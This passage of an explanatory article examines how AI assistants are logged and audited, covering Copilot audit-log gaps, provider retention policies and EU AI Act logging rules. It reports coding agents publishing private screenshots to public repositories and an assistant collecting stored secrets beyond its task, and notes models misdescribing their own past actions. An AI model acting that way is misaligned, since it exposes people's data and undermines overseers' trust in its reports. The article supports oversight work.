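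This was an outside agent, not a compromised assistant, but a company could use the same kind of alarm for its own assistant. The alarm responded to the bulk retrieval within a day, but nobody noticed the smaller access five days earlier. An assistant that leaked one customer's record a day might never make enough requests to set off the alarm.

Coding agents have also published private material by accident. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, reports that more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations were publicly visible on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had asked their agents to show screenshots of proposed changes, but GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images. The agents instead created public repositories, put the images there and linked to them, so the developers saw the screenshots they had asked for.

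A log of tool calls and their arguments should show when an agent creates a public repository, which is a conspicuous action. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains why companies' usual checks missed such repositories. Companies tend to check only their own GitHub accounts, but by Glow's count, 93% of the cases were under employees' personal usernames. In addition, programs that search for leaked passwords read text but not images. Heaton writes that the agents had been publishing screenshots this way for a few months before outside researchers found the images.

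In another case, the agent itself disclosed the leak. On 22 November, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a coding assistant had exposed live passwords and HR access tokens across ten sessions. During a routine code review, it couldn't find a configuration file and collected all the computer's stored variables instead.

The assistant's admission is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of what the assistant exposed, because models can describe their past actions wrongly. A log of the files it read and the text it sent out would be much better evidence. If the log covered all ten sessions, it would also show the repetition, which is easy to miss when looking at one session at a time.

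No one has shown that any of these agents was secretly serving a third party. The cases can't provide a detection rate, because nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed. The delay before detection ranged from five days at WorkOS to a few months for the screenshots.

### When the log is wrong

For some time before August 2025, companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot could not safely assume that nobody had opened a file just because it had no log entry. Investigators normally make that assumption.

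Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had read the file. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, found the problem by chance on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that used the log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) adds that the audit event didn't capture the file's name. An investigator could therefore have seen that an employee used Copilot, but not which document Copilot had opened for them.

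Korman reported the flaw at once, and Microsoft said it would release a full fix on 17 August. It later emerged that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had told Microsoft about the same problem a year earlier. The gap therefore lasted at least a year, and both people known to have reported it were outsiders.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman it had no plans to disclose it. It didn't issue a public vulnerability number either, on the grounds that the fix was automatic and customers didn't need to do anything. heise online's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had not informed those affected.

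Korman's objection that customers needed to know seems right to me, especially for hospitals and other organisations that must be able to show who read a record. Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a flaw that endangers customers only until it is fixed, but this fix couldn't restore the missing entries. A company investigating a departing employee in 2026 might rely on a log from early 2025 and wrongly clear them.

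Logs of changes to assistants have had gaps too. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio wasn't recording four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation said it recorded. This discovery was made by chance too, while the researchers were studying a phishing method. They reported the gaps in September 2025 and confirmed in October that Microsoft had fixed all four, but later found that two kinds of change were still not being logged consistently. Someone who could change an assistant's settings without a log entry could compromise it and leave investigators with no record of who made the change or when.

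A company can test for gaps like these without knowing their cause. An employee can ask the assistant to open 100 known files in varied ways, then check that the log contains all 100 names. If the log drops 5% of accesses at random, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one name will be missing, which would expose the fault. The test could still miss a gap that depends on an unusual request. If the company stores replies, it can also search them for summaries of files that don't appear in the access log.

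### Who should keep the conversations?

Conversation text is the most useful part of a log and the most dangerous to store. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes one way it can leak. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets a developer approve an action permanently and records the approval in a file. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files that developers had published with their code, and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of the code, shared settings and stored chat transcripts.

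In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their conversations with its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* notes that Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if its software flagged a possible violation of its rules. Customers whose contracts promised zero data retention had to give that up to use the new models.

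Anthropic argues that some attacks can't be recognised from a single request. For example, an attacker may reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until the model answers one version. In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might harm its business, but called it "essential" for detecting such attacks.

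As predicted, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the private questions.

OpenAI agreed that single requests can look harmless. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) describes a different solution, Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Software looks for suspicious patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity but don't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation, for instance to appeal.

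"Zero data retention" is therefore a slightly misleading name. OpenAI's staff have nothing to read, but a copy of the conversation still exists for the software to examine. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that the provider's own software has to decrypt and read the text wherever it is stored, and that neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit. The article also points out that courts can demand stored data. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. The order didn't affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no chats of theirs to preserve.

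The amount a thief could take is also easy to estimate. A thief with access to a provider's systems for one hour can copy the requests that arrive in that hour. If the provider also keeps 30 days of conversations in a form the thief can read, the thief can take about 720 times as much, assuming steady traffic. Encryption with the customer's keys would prevent most of this, unless the thief can also get into the software that decrypts the text.

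Anthropic has since moved towards a similar design with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced along with Fable 5.1. The Stack reports that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can keep it in their own cloud accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Moving the data therefore doesn't by itself rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

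Anthropic's latest terms, which also cover Fable 5.2, keep its standard policies as the default for commercial customers. The new safeguards are due in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible organisations can use the models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. OpenAI planned to start rolling out its system in September, only to eligible business customers.

Both companies designed their systems to catch customers who misuse a model, so the systems probably wouldn't flag a model that favours one supplier. The stored conversations could still help an investigator who already suspects something, if they are kept long enough. Thirty days would have been enough at WorkOS. But the earliest thefts that Dragos detected happened about four months before OpenRouter announced its findings, and a 30-day record of them would have been gone by then.

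Customers who store their own conversations can keep them for longer. But a slant often shows up only when someone compares many users' conversations, and an investigator could do this across companies only if they agreed to share their records.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants or judge whether someone can have a loan. These systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

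The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duty may therefore take effect later than the original date.

The Act doesn't generally require a high-risk system's logs to include the full text of prompts and replies, so a company could comply and still lack the evidence needed for a statistical test. A company might have to keep six months of logs for an assistant that ranks job applicants. An assistant that only summarises documents and drafts emails would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so this rule wouldn't require the company to keep logs for it.
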